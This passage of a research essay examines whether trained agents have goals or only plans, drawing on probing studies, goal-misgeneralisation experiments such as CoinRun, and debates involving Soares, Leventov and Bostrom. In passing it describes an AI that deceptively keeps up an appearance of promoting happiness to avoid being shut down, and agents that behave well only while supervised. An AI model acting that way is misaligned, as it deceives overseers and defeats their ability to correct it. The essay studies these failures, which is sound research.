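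Planning a rhyming word before writing the line is simpler than planning fifty moves of Sokoban, but it matters for Leventov's question because the model's basic training was to predict the next word. Predicting a rhyming poem well requires some anticipation of the rhyme, so training on prediction can produce plans without anyone rewarding the model for reaching a goal.

### Looking for the goal

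*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), by Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and others, is one of the best-known attempts to find a goal inside a network. They studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese, and found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by editing these channels. A goal realist might say they had found the network's goal and changed it.

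The edited channels may instead have made the network respond as though the cheese were somewhere else. If someone altered the parcel robot's map so that the recipient's house appeared on the wrong street, the robot would drive to that street because its map was wrong, but its goal would be the same. The experiment shows that the network uses the position of the cheese to choose its moves, but not which part of the network makes it treat cheese as something to approach.

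The same problem arises in language models. Arghal and colleagues, who tested GPT-OSS-20B in grids with keys and doors, also looked inside the model. They trained probes to predict what occupied each square from the model's activations just before it started to reason about its next move. A small neural network used as a probe got about 70% of squares right. On grids where this probe got 75.7%, a linear probe got only 39.1%, which suggests that the model doesn't store the map in a simple form.

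The decoded maps were blurred. The probe found the goal square in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guess was on average less than two squares from the true position, even on 15-by-15 grids. It also frequently missed walls.

If the model's internal map of the grid is inaccurate, some of its mistakes might be sensible moves on that map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one.

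I don't think these figures establish much about goals. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map predicted its behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did. There are only four moves, and two of them are often equally good, so many wrong moves would fit a slightly different map by chance. Arghal and colleagues got better agreement when they allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as correct. Their explanation of the model's mistakes may well be right, but testing it would require comparing the decoded maps with maps that are equally blurred in random ways.

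They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activations. Their best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, up from 41.5% before reasoning. Longer plans were harder to decode, and before reasoning the probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do this in 0.1% of cases, but a probe could beat that just by learning that paths through a grid often continue in a straight line.

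After the model reasoned, the overall accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The model seems to start with a rough map of the grid and work towards the next action, and the map then becomes harder to recover. If so, a researcher who examined the model only at the moment of action would learn a good deal about the next step but less about where it leads.

Attempts to change the model's choices by altering its activations mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is much like giving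 the model another grid, so it reveals little about where the model represents its goal. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that a causal link between these representations and behaviour has not yet been established.

### Why plans are easier to find

So far, the evidence for plans is much stronger than the evidence for goals. Researchers have decoded plans from trained networks, and when they edited those plans, behaviour changed as predicted, in some cases almost every time. For goals, they have mainly found representations of the positions of things the agent goes to.

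Part of this difference comes from the methods. Researchers need labeled examples to train a probe. They can label a plan by checking what the agent does a few moves later, such as whether it pushes the box to the right, but no single later move shows what the agent's goal was. The Sokoban network also always had the same goal, so no probe could learn to distinguish that goal from another, however the network stored it.

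Xu and Rivera tried to avoid this problem by comparing networks trained on rare rewards with networks trained on frequent ones, assuming that rare rewards make a system more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this approach relies on the probe generalising from examples of supposedly goal-directed systems. If the assumption is wrong, the probe may have learned to detect how a network was trained instead of whether it is goal-directed.

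A failure to find a goal is also weak evidence that there isn't one. In the 2024 Sokoban study, a probe for the next target had a causal effect of at most 13.2%, compared with 82.5% for the probe for box directions. The later study nonetheless showed that plans start from the targets, and that probes can pick up information that merely accompanies what the network uses. For example, editing the agent's planned movements with a probe worked only 20.7% of the time, whereas editing the right channels directly worked 53.2% of the time.

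### What would show a goal apart from a plan?

In the Sokoban network, the target squares have their own channels, so the network encodes them separately from the path to them. Claude 3.5 Haiku still rhymed after its planned word was removed, which suggests that it also represents the requirement to rhyme separately from the word, although we don't know in what form. Neither result shows that a network has a goal that we could change on its own.

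Suppose an engineer suspects that a group of activations in the parcel robot represents its goal. If so, the activations should stay the same when the bridge closes and the robot makes a new plan. But staying the same doesn't prove that they represent the goal, because they could instead represent a waypoint that every plan shares, such as "across the river".

The engineer should then change the activations to represent a different house. If these activations represent the goal, the robot should drive to that house by any open route, even through streets it never saw in training. A probe of its map should still show the first house in its true location. Otherwise, the engineer may have changed only the robot's beliefs, as in the other reading of the maze experiment. The test should include unfamiliar streets because a score can clearly affect a system's choices but describe them poorly outside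 familiar cases, as in Belrose and Pope's hospital example.

For Sokoban, the corresponding experiment would be to make the network push boxes to some other kind of square while it still represented the board correctly. The network's goal seems to lie in its weights, so the researchers would probably have to edit those instead of its activations. They have already edited the weights to lengthen the network's plans, though not to change its goal. Making the connections that extend plans 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

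A language model agent has a more obvious place for its goal, the prompt. A user can change the destination there, and the agent will go to the new one with no change to its weights. But GPT-OSS-20B also went out of its way to collect useless keys, which nobody had asked it to do. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. To find out whether this is a second goal or a habit, researchers would have to locate and remove whatever makes the model collect keys. If the model then stopped collecting useless keys but still fetched the ones that open doors, the tendency would be separate from its ability to plan. If it also became worse at opening doors, the two would be mixed together, like the compassion and skill of Carlsmith's farm worker.

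## What is goal misgeneralisation if goals are not the basic unit?

If GPT-OSS-20B fetched useless keys because training had given it the goal of getting keys, that would be a mild case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI acts competently in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. In a 2023 comment, Leventov suspected that the concepts of goals and goal misgeneralisation were not very important. But researchers have produced this failure in many experiments, so anyone who shares his suspicion needs another way to describe what went wrong in them.

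### Failing to act well and acting well for the wrong end

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They consider an agent that learns by maximising a reward, R, and then acts in an environment unlike the one it trained in. If it no longer does anything sensible there, its capabilities have failed to generalise. If it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward, R′, and so earns little R, its goal has misgeneralised.

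Their formal definition counts a policy as a case of goal misgeneralisation if its reward is low and the agent hypothesis explains its path better than the device hypothesis does. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. A path to the goal's former location had a surprise of 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, so it counted as goal misgeneralisation. For a policy that could follow only one fixed route and otherwise moved at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so it counted as a loss of capability.

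Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does that task well in the given setting. The model is capable of a task if slight tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, would make it do the task well. Its goal has misgeneralised if it is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent only with some other goal. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the model need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. Both definitions therefore concern behavioural goals, and either could apply to Leventov's agents.

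One of their experiments shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and received one penalty after another. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

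The failure doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for the missing values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded with a question about the value of 6.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to study how well agents generalise. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the player dies, collects the coin or has taken 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

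Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent with the coin in random places it could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate alone is weak evidence that it is pursuing them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right collected it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely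 while the coin was visible behind it.

Other results agree only roughly on whether the agent noticed the coin at all. Shah and colleagues trained their own agent and found that it earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. The agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which may indicate a weak attraction to it. (Armstrong and colleagues scored the game differently, so we can't compare their percentages directly with those of Langosco and colleagues.)

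When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and a larger share increased the effect. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by spreading coins over the last 20% of each training level. Their agent later found coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also compared two parts of the agent. The *actor* chooses moves, while the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come and is used to train the actor. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The researchers also built an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent therefore contained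 two different substitutes for "get the coin", which were the critic's high estimate at the wall and the actor's tendency to move right.

### Why training allows it, and what prevents it

In the years since these experiments, researchers have proposed several remedies and tested how rare the revealing situations can be before ordinary training goes wrong. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a situation "distinguishing" if pursuing the substitute goal in it can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose that 1% of the parcel robot's training deliveries go to a different building from the rest. A robot that always drives to the usual building then earns 99% of the possible reward. If the training process can't reliably tell 99% from 100%, it may end with this robot.

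Their first theorem assumes that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, β their share after deployment, and C the loss that pursuing the substitute can cause in each of them. If α ≤ ε, training can produce a policy that pursues the substitute perfectly after deployment and falls short of the best possible reward by more than βC. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

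They study a remedy in which an adversary keeps changing the training situations, instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. It looks for situations in which the agent has the most *regret*, the difference between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. A robot that always drives to the usual building has no regret when the parcel belongs there and a great deal when it doesn't, so the adversary keeps giving it parcels for other buildings until it learns to deliver them. Their second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, whatever mixture of the available situations it meets.

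In practice, the regret method helped but did not always work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze. To produce the intended behaviour, ordinary training needed about 10% of the levels to be distinguishing in two of them and about 1% in the third. In a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, every version of the regret method worked at 1%. The strongest version, which edited levels and used the best possible score for each, worked at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

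But real training usually has to estimate the best possible score. In a maze with keys and chests, one version that estimated it performed worse than ordinary training. The agents rarely achieved a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the method could not accurately estimate how much reward they were missing. All versions also need a correct reward in those rare situations and some way to create or find them, and a developer who has never thought of a situation may have neither.

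Armstrong and colleagues instead let an agent explore the changed CoinRun levels without rewards and form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. After a person chose between the hypotheses, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that weighted the two hypotheses equally, without a person's help, got it in 65.42%. Asking a person is attractive when the agent can identify the right alternatives, but the method belongs to the researchers' company, which makes the result hard to check.

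Developers often supervise the individual steps of language model agents. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers models that score each step of another model's reasoning. The evidence for these scoring models comes mainly from mathematics, and it doesn't show that they can detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long series of actions. We should expect them to have trouble with this, because each step can be a sensible way to pursue the wrong objective.

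### Soares's two unfriendly AIs

Nate Soares's post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, to which Leventov was replying, argues that the term covers two different problems. In both of his cases, during training, an AI tells people jokes, buys them flowers and listens to their troubles.

The first AI has the goal of "making people happy", but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is more capable, it locks every person in a separate, heavily defended cell and fills them with opiates. The second AI has a mixture of drives, such as desires for energy and memory, but no goal of making people happy. At first, these drives happen to balance in a way that makes people happy. Greater capability upsets the balance, and the AI spends most of the universe's resources on things that involve little happiness.

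Soares says the solutions differ too. Developers would have to make the first AI's concept match theirs even in situations that only a very powerful system could reach. They would first have to get the second AI to care about one concept at all. He worries that people who confuse these problems will dismiss both as a lack of skill that smarter systems will outgrow, although knowing what people mean by happiness is different from caring about it.

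He considers "misgeneralisation" misleading in the first case and worse in the second. Primates had never been aiming at reproductive fitness, so when they became intelligent enough to invent condoms, they weren't misapplying a concept of fitness to a new situation.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that he uses "generalisation" neutrally. An agent receives rewards in some situations and later acts in others, and its generalisation is whatever determines what it does in those later situations. The "mis" expresses the programmer's view, as when someone says their software did the wrong thing. Another commenter objected that "misgeneralisation" still suggests a natural, correct way to generalise. They proposed "malgeneralization" instead, but worried that people might take it to imply malice.

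The objection has a good basis, because training data alone don't determine a correct generalisation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding afterwards, and let "saferous" mean safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. An AI trained on safe responses was also trained on saferous ones, and its data fit both descriptions equally well. In a harmless example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which could be right or wrong only relative to what the experimenters intended. That supports Byrnes's reading, in which the developer supplies the standard.

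A second defence of the term is that only the behavioural goal misgeneralises. In training, "get the coin", "go to the right" and "maximise reward" all described the CoinRun agent well. Once the coin was moved, "get the coin" no longer did. The commenter who proposed this defence compares the agent to an image classifier that seems to recognise huskies but has learned to recognise snow. The defence avoids any dispute about which goal the agent really had. However, it also reduces "the goal misgeneralised" to the claim that a description stopped fitting, which would be equally true of both of Soares's AIs.

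One of Langosco's co-authors joined the discussion and disagreed about the first AI, arguing that an AI rewarded for making people happy is still doing well on its training objective if it makes them happy in a way the developers didn't intend. On this view, the objective is at fault, and only the second AI is a case of goal misgeneralisation. Whether this is right depends on how the developers measured happiness. If they counted smiles, the opiates might score well, but if they asked people who could see the cells, the opiates would score badly and the first AI would also have misgeneralised. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an AI can have both faults at once, learning the wrong lesson from an objective that was already wrong.

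The co-author also called their formal definition flawed. It compares the agent's goal to a reward function, but an agent's world model may extend beyond its training environment, so the agent could have goals about things to which the reward function assigns no value. It is also doubtful whether we can extend a reward function to situations outside training. The co-author knew of no definition without comparable flaws.

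### Four causes of one wrong delivery

If we describe the agent by its predictions and plans instead, we can say more about what went wrong. Suppose that in training, the parcel robot always delivered to Ana, who lived in a building where a porter took parcels up to the flats. The robot received its reward once she had the parcel. Ana then moves to a house in the next street, and the company enters her new address. The robot drives to the old building and gives her parcel to the porter, who doesn't know where she went. At least four faults could have caused this mistake.

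**A false prediction.** The robot may prefer the intended outcome, "Ana has the parcel", while its world model still predicts that the porter will take the parcel up to her. We can detect this fault by comparing the predicted outcome with what happens, or by telling the robot that the porter can no longer reach Ana. If it then drives to her house, its preferences were fine, and the remedy is a more accurate world model.

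In a related fault, some planning agents generate target states they could never reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, used an agent's experience to train an evaluator to recognise which targets are feasible and reject the others. Adding it to existing agents significantly reduced their delusional behaviour. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such an evaluator also reduces goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is less likely to favour a problematic target. For the parcel robot, the evaluator could reject "Ana has the parcel in her old flat", but there would be no reason for it to reject "the porter has the parcel", which the robot can easily bring about.

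**A wrong preferred outcome.** The robot may correctly predict that Ana will go without her parcel, but prefer the outcome "the porter has the parcel", which always coincided with the intended outcome in training. Correcting its beliefs won't change its choice. To reveal the fault, we have to separate the two outcomes, for example by having Ana wait beside the porter's desk and seeing who gets the parcel. An engineer who can find the preferred outcomes can rewrite them. Otherwise, the robot needs more training on deliveries where giving the parcel to the porter doesn't get it to the recipient, which the regret method would seek out. Soares's first AI has this fault in a single preferred outcome, and his second has several preferred outcomes, none of which is happiness.

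**A waypoint that training turned into a target.** Perhaps the robot still prefers that Ana has the parcel, but its route planner now includes giving it to the porter in every plan because that step was part of every successful plan in training. After the porter takes the parcel, this robot will try to get it from him to Ana, whereas a robot that only wants the porter to have it would stop. The remedy is to let the planner leave the step out and to judge that step only by whether it helps Ana get her parcel.

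Langosco and colleagues observed this behaviour in a maze where an agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

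Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

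Finally, the robot may have no predictions, preferences or plan, only a learned habit of crossing the bridge, taking the second left, stopping at the desk and releasing the parcel. Closing a street on its route would reveal the habit, as it would for a robot that follows a stored list of turns.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows how an agent can cause this through its own behaviour. The agent saw a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and had to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It learned to take a different path for each colour, so it could choose the goal from its position without remembering the signal. When the researchers added ice in the middle that made it slip from one path to the other, its performance dropped because it could no longer choose the right goal. The task was the same, and the agent had enough memory to solve it.

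Here the agent created the misleading pattern by always taking the same paths, whereas in CoinRun the experimenters created it by putting every coin in the same place. Varying the agent's starting points, forcing it to take detours, or giving it a planner should therefore help against habits. *Breaking Habits* (2025) looks for a remedy in the training method by studying the role of the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation.

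Three tests would distinguish the four robots:

| Fault | We tell it the porter can't reach Ana | Ana waits beside the porter's desk | We close the usual street |
|---|---|---|---|
| False prediction | Drives to Ana's house | Gives her the parcel | Finds another way |
| Wrong preferred outcome | Still goes to the porter | Gives it to the porter and leaves | Finds another way |
| Waypoint turned into a target | Still goes to the porter, then tries to reach Ana | Gives it to the porter, then tries to get it to Ana | Finds another way |
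| Habit | No change | Gives it to the porter and leaves | Stops or gets lost |

We can describe the false prediction and the habit without the word "goal". In the first case the robot is wrong about the porter, and in the second it repeats a sequence of actions. We need "goal" or a synonym to describe the wrong preferred outcome, because the robot predicts accurately and plans well for what it prefers. To describe the waypoint, we also need to distinguish what the robot is ultimately trying to achieve from what it does on the way. A list of predicted states and actions wouldn't contain that distinction, since "the porter has the parcel" appears in the plans of all three robots that plan.

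Shah and colleagues' definition could apply to all four robots. Each behaves as if its goal were to give parcels to the porter, and each could probably learn to deliver to Ana's house with a little tuning. The first might need only a single corrected fact. An engineer can use the definition to recognise a dangerous kind of failure, but not to find which part to repair. Leventov's vocabulary improves on this by separating faults that the standard term groups together, provided it keeps preferred outcomes as a separate item.

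### Which fault did the CoinRun agent have?

The critic made a literally false prediction, since it predicted a reward at the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. But the critic is used only to train the actor. In the test, the actor selected the moves, and it went through the permeable wall and away from the place the critic rated highest. The critic's error may have affected what the actor learned, but it can't explain why the actor moved away from that place.

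The permeable wall also counts against the idea that reaching the wall was the actor's target. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor pursues "move right". This could mean that it prefers states further to the right and chooses its moves accordingly, or that it has a habit of pressing right and good reflexes for avoiding monsters. Moving right could also have started as a step towards the coin and become a target itself during training. All three would produce an agent that ignores a coin behind it and jumps at the wall forever.

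None of these experiments looked for a plan inside the actor or tested whether it predicted the results of its moves. Its ability to handle new levels doesn't show that it plans, because a rule such as "go right, and jump when something is in the way" also works in many levels. Researchers could test for planning with a level where the agent can get further right only by first going left for longer than any detour in training. An agent that plans to reach the right-hand end should take the detour, while one that follows a habit should get stuck. Even then, researchers would have to look inside the network to tell whether the end of the level is the outcome the agent prefers or a waypoint to something else, because the agent never showed any sign of wanting something beyond it.

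Adding levels with randomly placed coins doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because training on them penalises a false prediction, a wrong preference, an outdated waypoint and a bad habit alike. Varied training is therefore a good remedy when nobody knows the cause, but for the same reason its success is weak evidence about what the cause was.

### Does replanning protect against misgeneralisation?

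Leventov says that agents can abandon any predicted state at every step. If so, frequent replanning would keep some faults, but not others, from making an agent pursue the wrong thing for long.

Replanning can correct a false prediction once the robot observes something that contradicts it. If the robot sees Ana's name missing from the list of residents, it can lower the probability that the porter will reach her and choose another plan before it lets go of the parcel. This only works if the evidence arrives in time and the robot updates its world model with it, because planning again from the same false model will produce the same mistake.

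Replanning can also remove a waypoint, but only if the robot replans at the right level. If the route planner can choose its waypoints again, it will drop the porter once he stops being useful. If only the steering controller replans, it will keep finding new ways to reach him. Replanning won't remove the waypoint if training gave it a value of its own in the robot's scoring rule, because it has then become a preferred outcome.

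Replanning does not correct a wrong preferred outcome, however often the robot does it. Suppose the robot's preferred distribution is 0.9 for "the porter has the parcel" and 0.1 for any other outcome. Driving to the old building gets the parcel to him with probability 0.8, and driving to Ana's house never does. The risks are 0.044 and 2.303, so with γ = 1 the robot picks the old building with probability 0.91. If nothing else changes, that probability will be the same at every junction, because the robot ranks each new plan against the same preferred distribution. With γ = 10, it will almost never go to Ana's house.

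Ngo and colleagues point out that improving a planning agent's model of how actions change the world would probably reduce capability failures, but could increase goal misgeneralisation if the model that scores outcomes is systematically biased. The agent would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A parcel robot with a poor map might get lost and return to the depot, where someone would notice the parcel, but with a good map it would reach the porter every time.

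Replanning doesn't help a robot that has only a habit, because it has no plans to revise. The CoinRun agent's network had no memory and chose each move from the current picture, so no earlier decision committed it to running right. It could have turned back for the coin at any step, but it generally didn't. Being free to change course is therefore not enough unless something also leads the agent to do so.

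### Leaving out goals and plans altogether

Some researchers prefer to describe only an agent's behaviour. On this view, an agent is aligned in a situation if it behaves well there, and the important question is whether it also behaves well in other situations. They argue that we can't observe an agent's true goal directly, that it may not have a coherent one, and that a bad goal matters only because it predicts bad behaviour. This description also covers an agent that behaves well only while people are watching, because the end of supervision is a change in situation.

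This framing is useful because researchers can test it directly and because it applies to the parcel robot whichever of the four faults it has. Developers could also act on it without diagnosing the fault, by training agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe.

The weakness of this framing is that conditions can change in endless ways, and we can't tell from past behaviour which changes to test. We would expect the parcel robot to fail when Ana and the porter are in different places, but not when someone repaints the lobby, because we have an idea of what it might be predicting or trying to achieve. People worry more about the end of supervision than about most other changes because it would matter to an agent with a hidden goal. The framing's proponents accept that goals remain useful, and that trying to be safe and failing is different from not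 trying.

Asking for help also depends on noticing that something is wrong. In CoinRun, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did worse than a simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it. That rule suits CoinRun because an agent that misses the coin wanders around until it dies or runs out of time. The parcel robot would hand over Ana's parcel on schedule and drive home, so the rule would never trigger a request for help.

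## If an AI's model of the world matched ours, would its goals match too?

An engineer who found that the parcel robot preferred the wrong outcome could try to rewrite that one preference. Leventov recommends a much larger job. In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, he argues that people should align an AI's whole generative model with their own. He divides the model into three overlapping parts, which we can apply to the instruction "make people happy":

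| Part of the model | What it contains | A question it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Epistemology, rationality, logic and ethical deliberation | How do we know that people are happy, and does it matter if other living beings become unhappy on the way? |
| Science | Laws of physics and rules of thumb about society, markets and psychology | What does it mean for a person to be happy? |
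| Fact | The present state of the world, such as the suicide rate in each country | Who is unhappy now? |

His argument then runs as follows:

1. Agents that share their methodology, science and facts will reach the same predictions and plans.
2. If they reach the same predictions and plans, goal alignment will take care of itself.
3. If their methodology and science differ, any goal that one gives the other will probably misgeneralise or otherwise break down.
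4. People should therefore align generative models, because aligning goals alone is futile.

Leventov considers methodology the most important part, because agents that reason alike can in principle come to agree on science, and then on facts. The instruction to make people happy doesn't specify how many people should be happy, whether the happiness of AIs counts, or whether uploading human minds to computers would be more ethical. An AI that reasoned about ethics as we do could fill these gaps as we would. Leventov thinks giving the instruction to any other AI would almost certainly fail.

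### Two copies and one charger

A commenter on Leventov's post imagined cloning an agent and putting both copies in a place with only enough resources for one. The copies would have the same generative model, but they would have to compete. Leventov called this a valid caveat and said he should have paid more attention to game theory.

Suppose two identical parcel robots reach a charger that has enough power for only one of them. Each assigns a probability of 0.9 to its preferred outcome, "I deliver my parcel". If a robot tries to take the charger, it expects to deliver with probability 0.5, and if it gives way, it can't deliver. The risks of these two actions are 0.511 and 2.303, so with γ = 1 each robot tries to take the charger with probability 0.86. They both try about 73% of the time.

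The first premise is true of these robots, since each makes the same predictions about what will happen if it gives way and forms the same plan, "I take the charger". The second premise is false, because "I" refers to a different robot in each case, so the same plan puts them in conflict. If both robots instead wanted Ana's parcel to arrive, they would agree that whichever of them was carrying the parcel should get the charger.

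The copies don't share every fact, since only one of them can truthfully think "I am the robot on the left". If that means they don't share a model, then no two agents ever do, and the argument doesn't apply to anyone. Sharing a model may still help the robots, because both can foresee that a fight would waste power and might agree to toss a coin. Leventov later acknowledged that even agents with the same methodology and science usually have to communicate and coordinate to align their goals. For people and AIs that need the same land or electricity, this coordination could be most of the problem.

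### Knowing what people mean by happiness

An AI could understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares expects any AI powerful enough to transform the world to be able to work out what people mean by happiness. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people with opioids doesn't count as making them happy. He thinks the hard part is making the AI pursue that concept.

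He describes one way an AI's goals could differ from ours even if its model of the world matched ours. Developers reward an AI when it makes people happy, and separately train it to learn what people mean by "happy". The first process produces the concept that guides its actions, and the second produces the concept it uses to answer questions. Both concepts fit the training examples, but they might differ greatly in extreme situations that never came up in training.

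In the simple case of the parcel robot, correcting its beliefs doesn't change its choice, because it prefers the porter to have Ana's parcel. A better model of people could make a fault in an AI's goals harder to find. Soares mentions an AI that cares about something other than happiness but knows that people will shut it down unless it seems to be promoting happiness. The more accurately it predicts what people will notice, the better it can keep up that appearance.

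However, the knowledge an AI needs isn't always easy to acquire. Soares thinks that in the long run an AI should aim at something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. He expects an AI to have more trouble representing this goal than representing happy people, because people have written far less about what a world that fulfilled it would contain. For goals like this, Leventov is right that agreement on ethics and science would matter a great deal.

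### Do beliefs determine ends?

Philosophers have long discussed the gap between knowing and caring. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume rejects the common opinion that reason and passion fight for control of us and that virtue consists in obeying reason. As Mattey explains in a commentary, Hume held that only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse to act, and that reason produces no impulses. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The philosopher David Lewis, whom Junker and colleagues quote, stated the modern version as "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief.

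In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. A highly intelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may have too little memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

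The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if beliefs can sometimes motivate action, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that motivate. Bostrom gives a similar answer to people who think there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and an agent could have much of that skill while lacking whatever it takes to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational but could still be excellent at planning.

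This does not directly refute Leventov, because his "methodology" covers more than Bostrom's "intelligence". But it shows that any guarantee of shared goals would have to come from the ethics in that methodology. Two agents could agree on logic, evidence, physics, psychology and every present fact and still have opposite goals, like the parcel robot before and after we reversed its preferences.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states only that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any goal we like. So an AI that learned its view of the world from people might still be likely to share some of their goals.

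Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models have already absorbed human values along with human knowledge, because they learn statistical patterns from human writing. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He adds that an intelligence without values would face the *frame problem*. It would have no way to judge what is relevant, so it would have to consider more possibilities than any computer could handle.

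The first argument gives some reason to expect language models to acquire knowledge and values together. But human writing records the values of swindlers as well as nurses, and a model that predicts text well has to learn both. Learning values this way is closer to knowing them than to caring about them, and which ones guide the model's behaviour will depend on its prompt and later training. The second argument shows at most that an intelligent agent needs some values to direct its attention. These need not be human values, since a machine that cared only about counting sand could use that goal to decide what was relevant.

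### Putting the ends into the model

Leventov's best reply to Soares, Hume and Bostrom is that they leave out part of the generative model. In active inference, the model includes the agent's preferred outcomes, and Leventov also lists ethical deliberation under methodology. Two robots with the same map and opposite preferences therefore have different generative models. So do an AI that pursues happiness as people understand it and an AI that merely knows what people mean by happiness. Neither pair is a counterexample to the claim that agents with matching models have matching goals.

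The reply succeeds, but it makes the claim much weaker. If matching the models includes matching the preferred outcomes, people have to align the AI's goals before the argument can begin, so goal alignment can't also be a result of the argument. An engineer who had aligned everything else would still have to find out what the AI preferred and change it if necessary, which is the work Leventov hoped to avoid.

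A more ambitious version would claim that agents need only share a method of ethical deliberation to arrive at the same ends. For ordinary beliefs, a shared method often does produce agreement. Suppose one parcel robot initially estimates that attempts to cross the bridge succeed with probability 0.9, another estimates 0.1, and each gives its initial estimate as much weight as ten observed attempts. After both watch 1,000 attempts, 800 of them successful, their estimates are 0.80 and 0.79.

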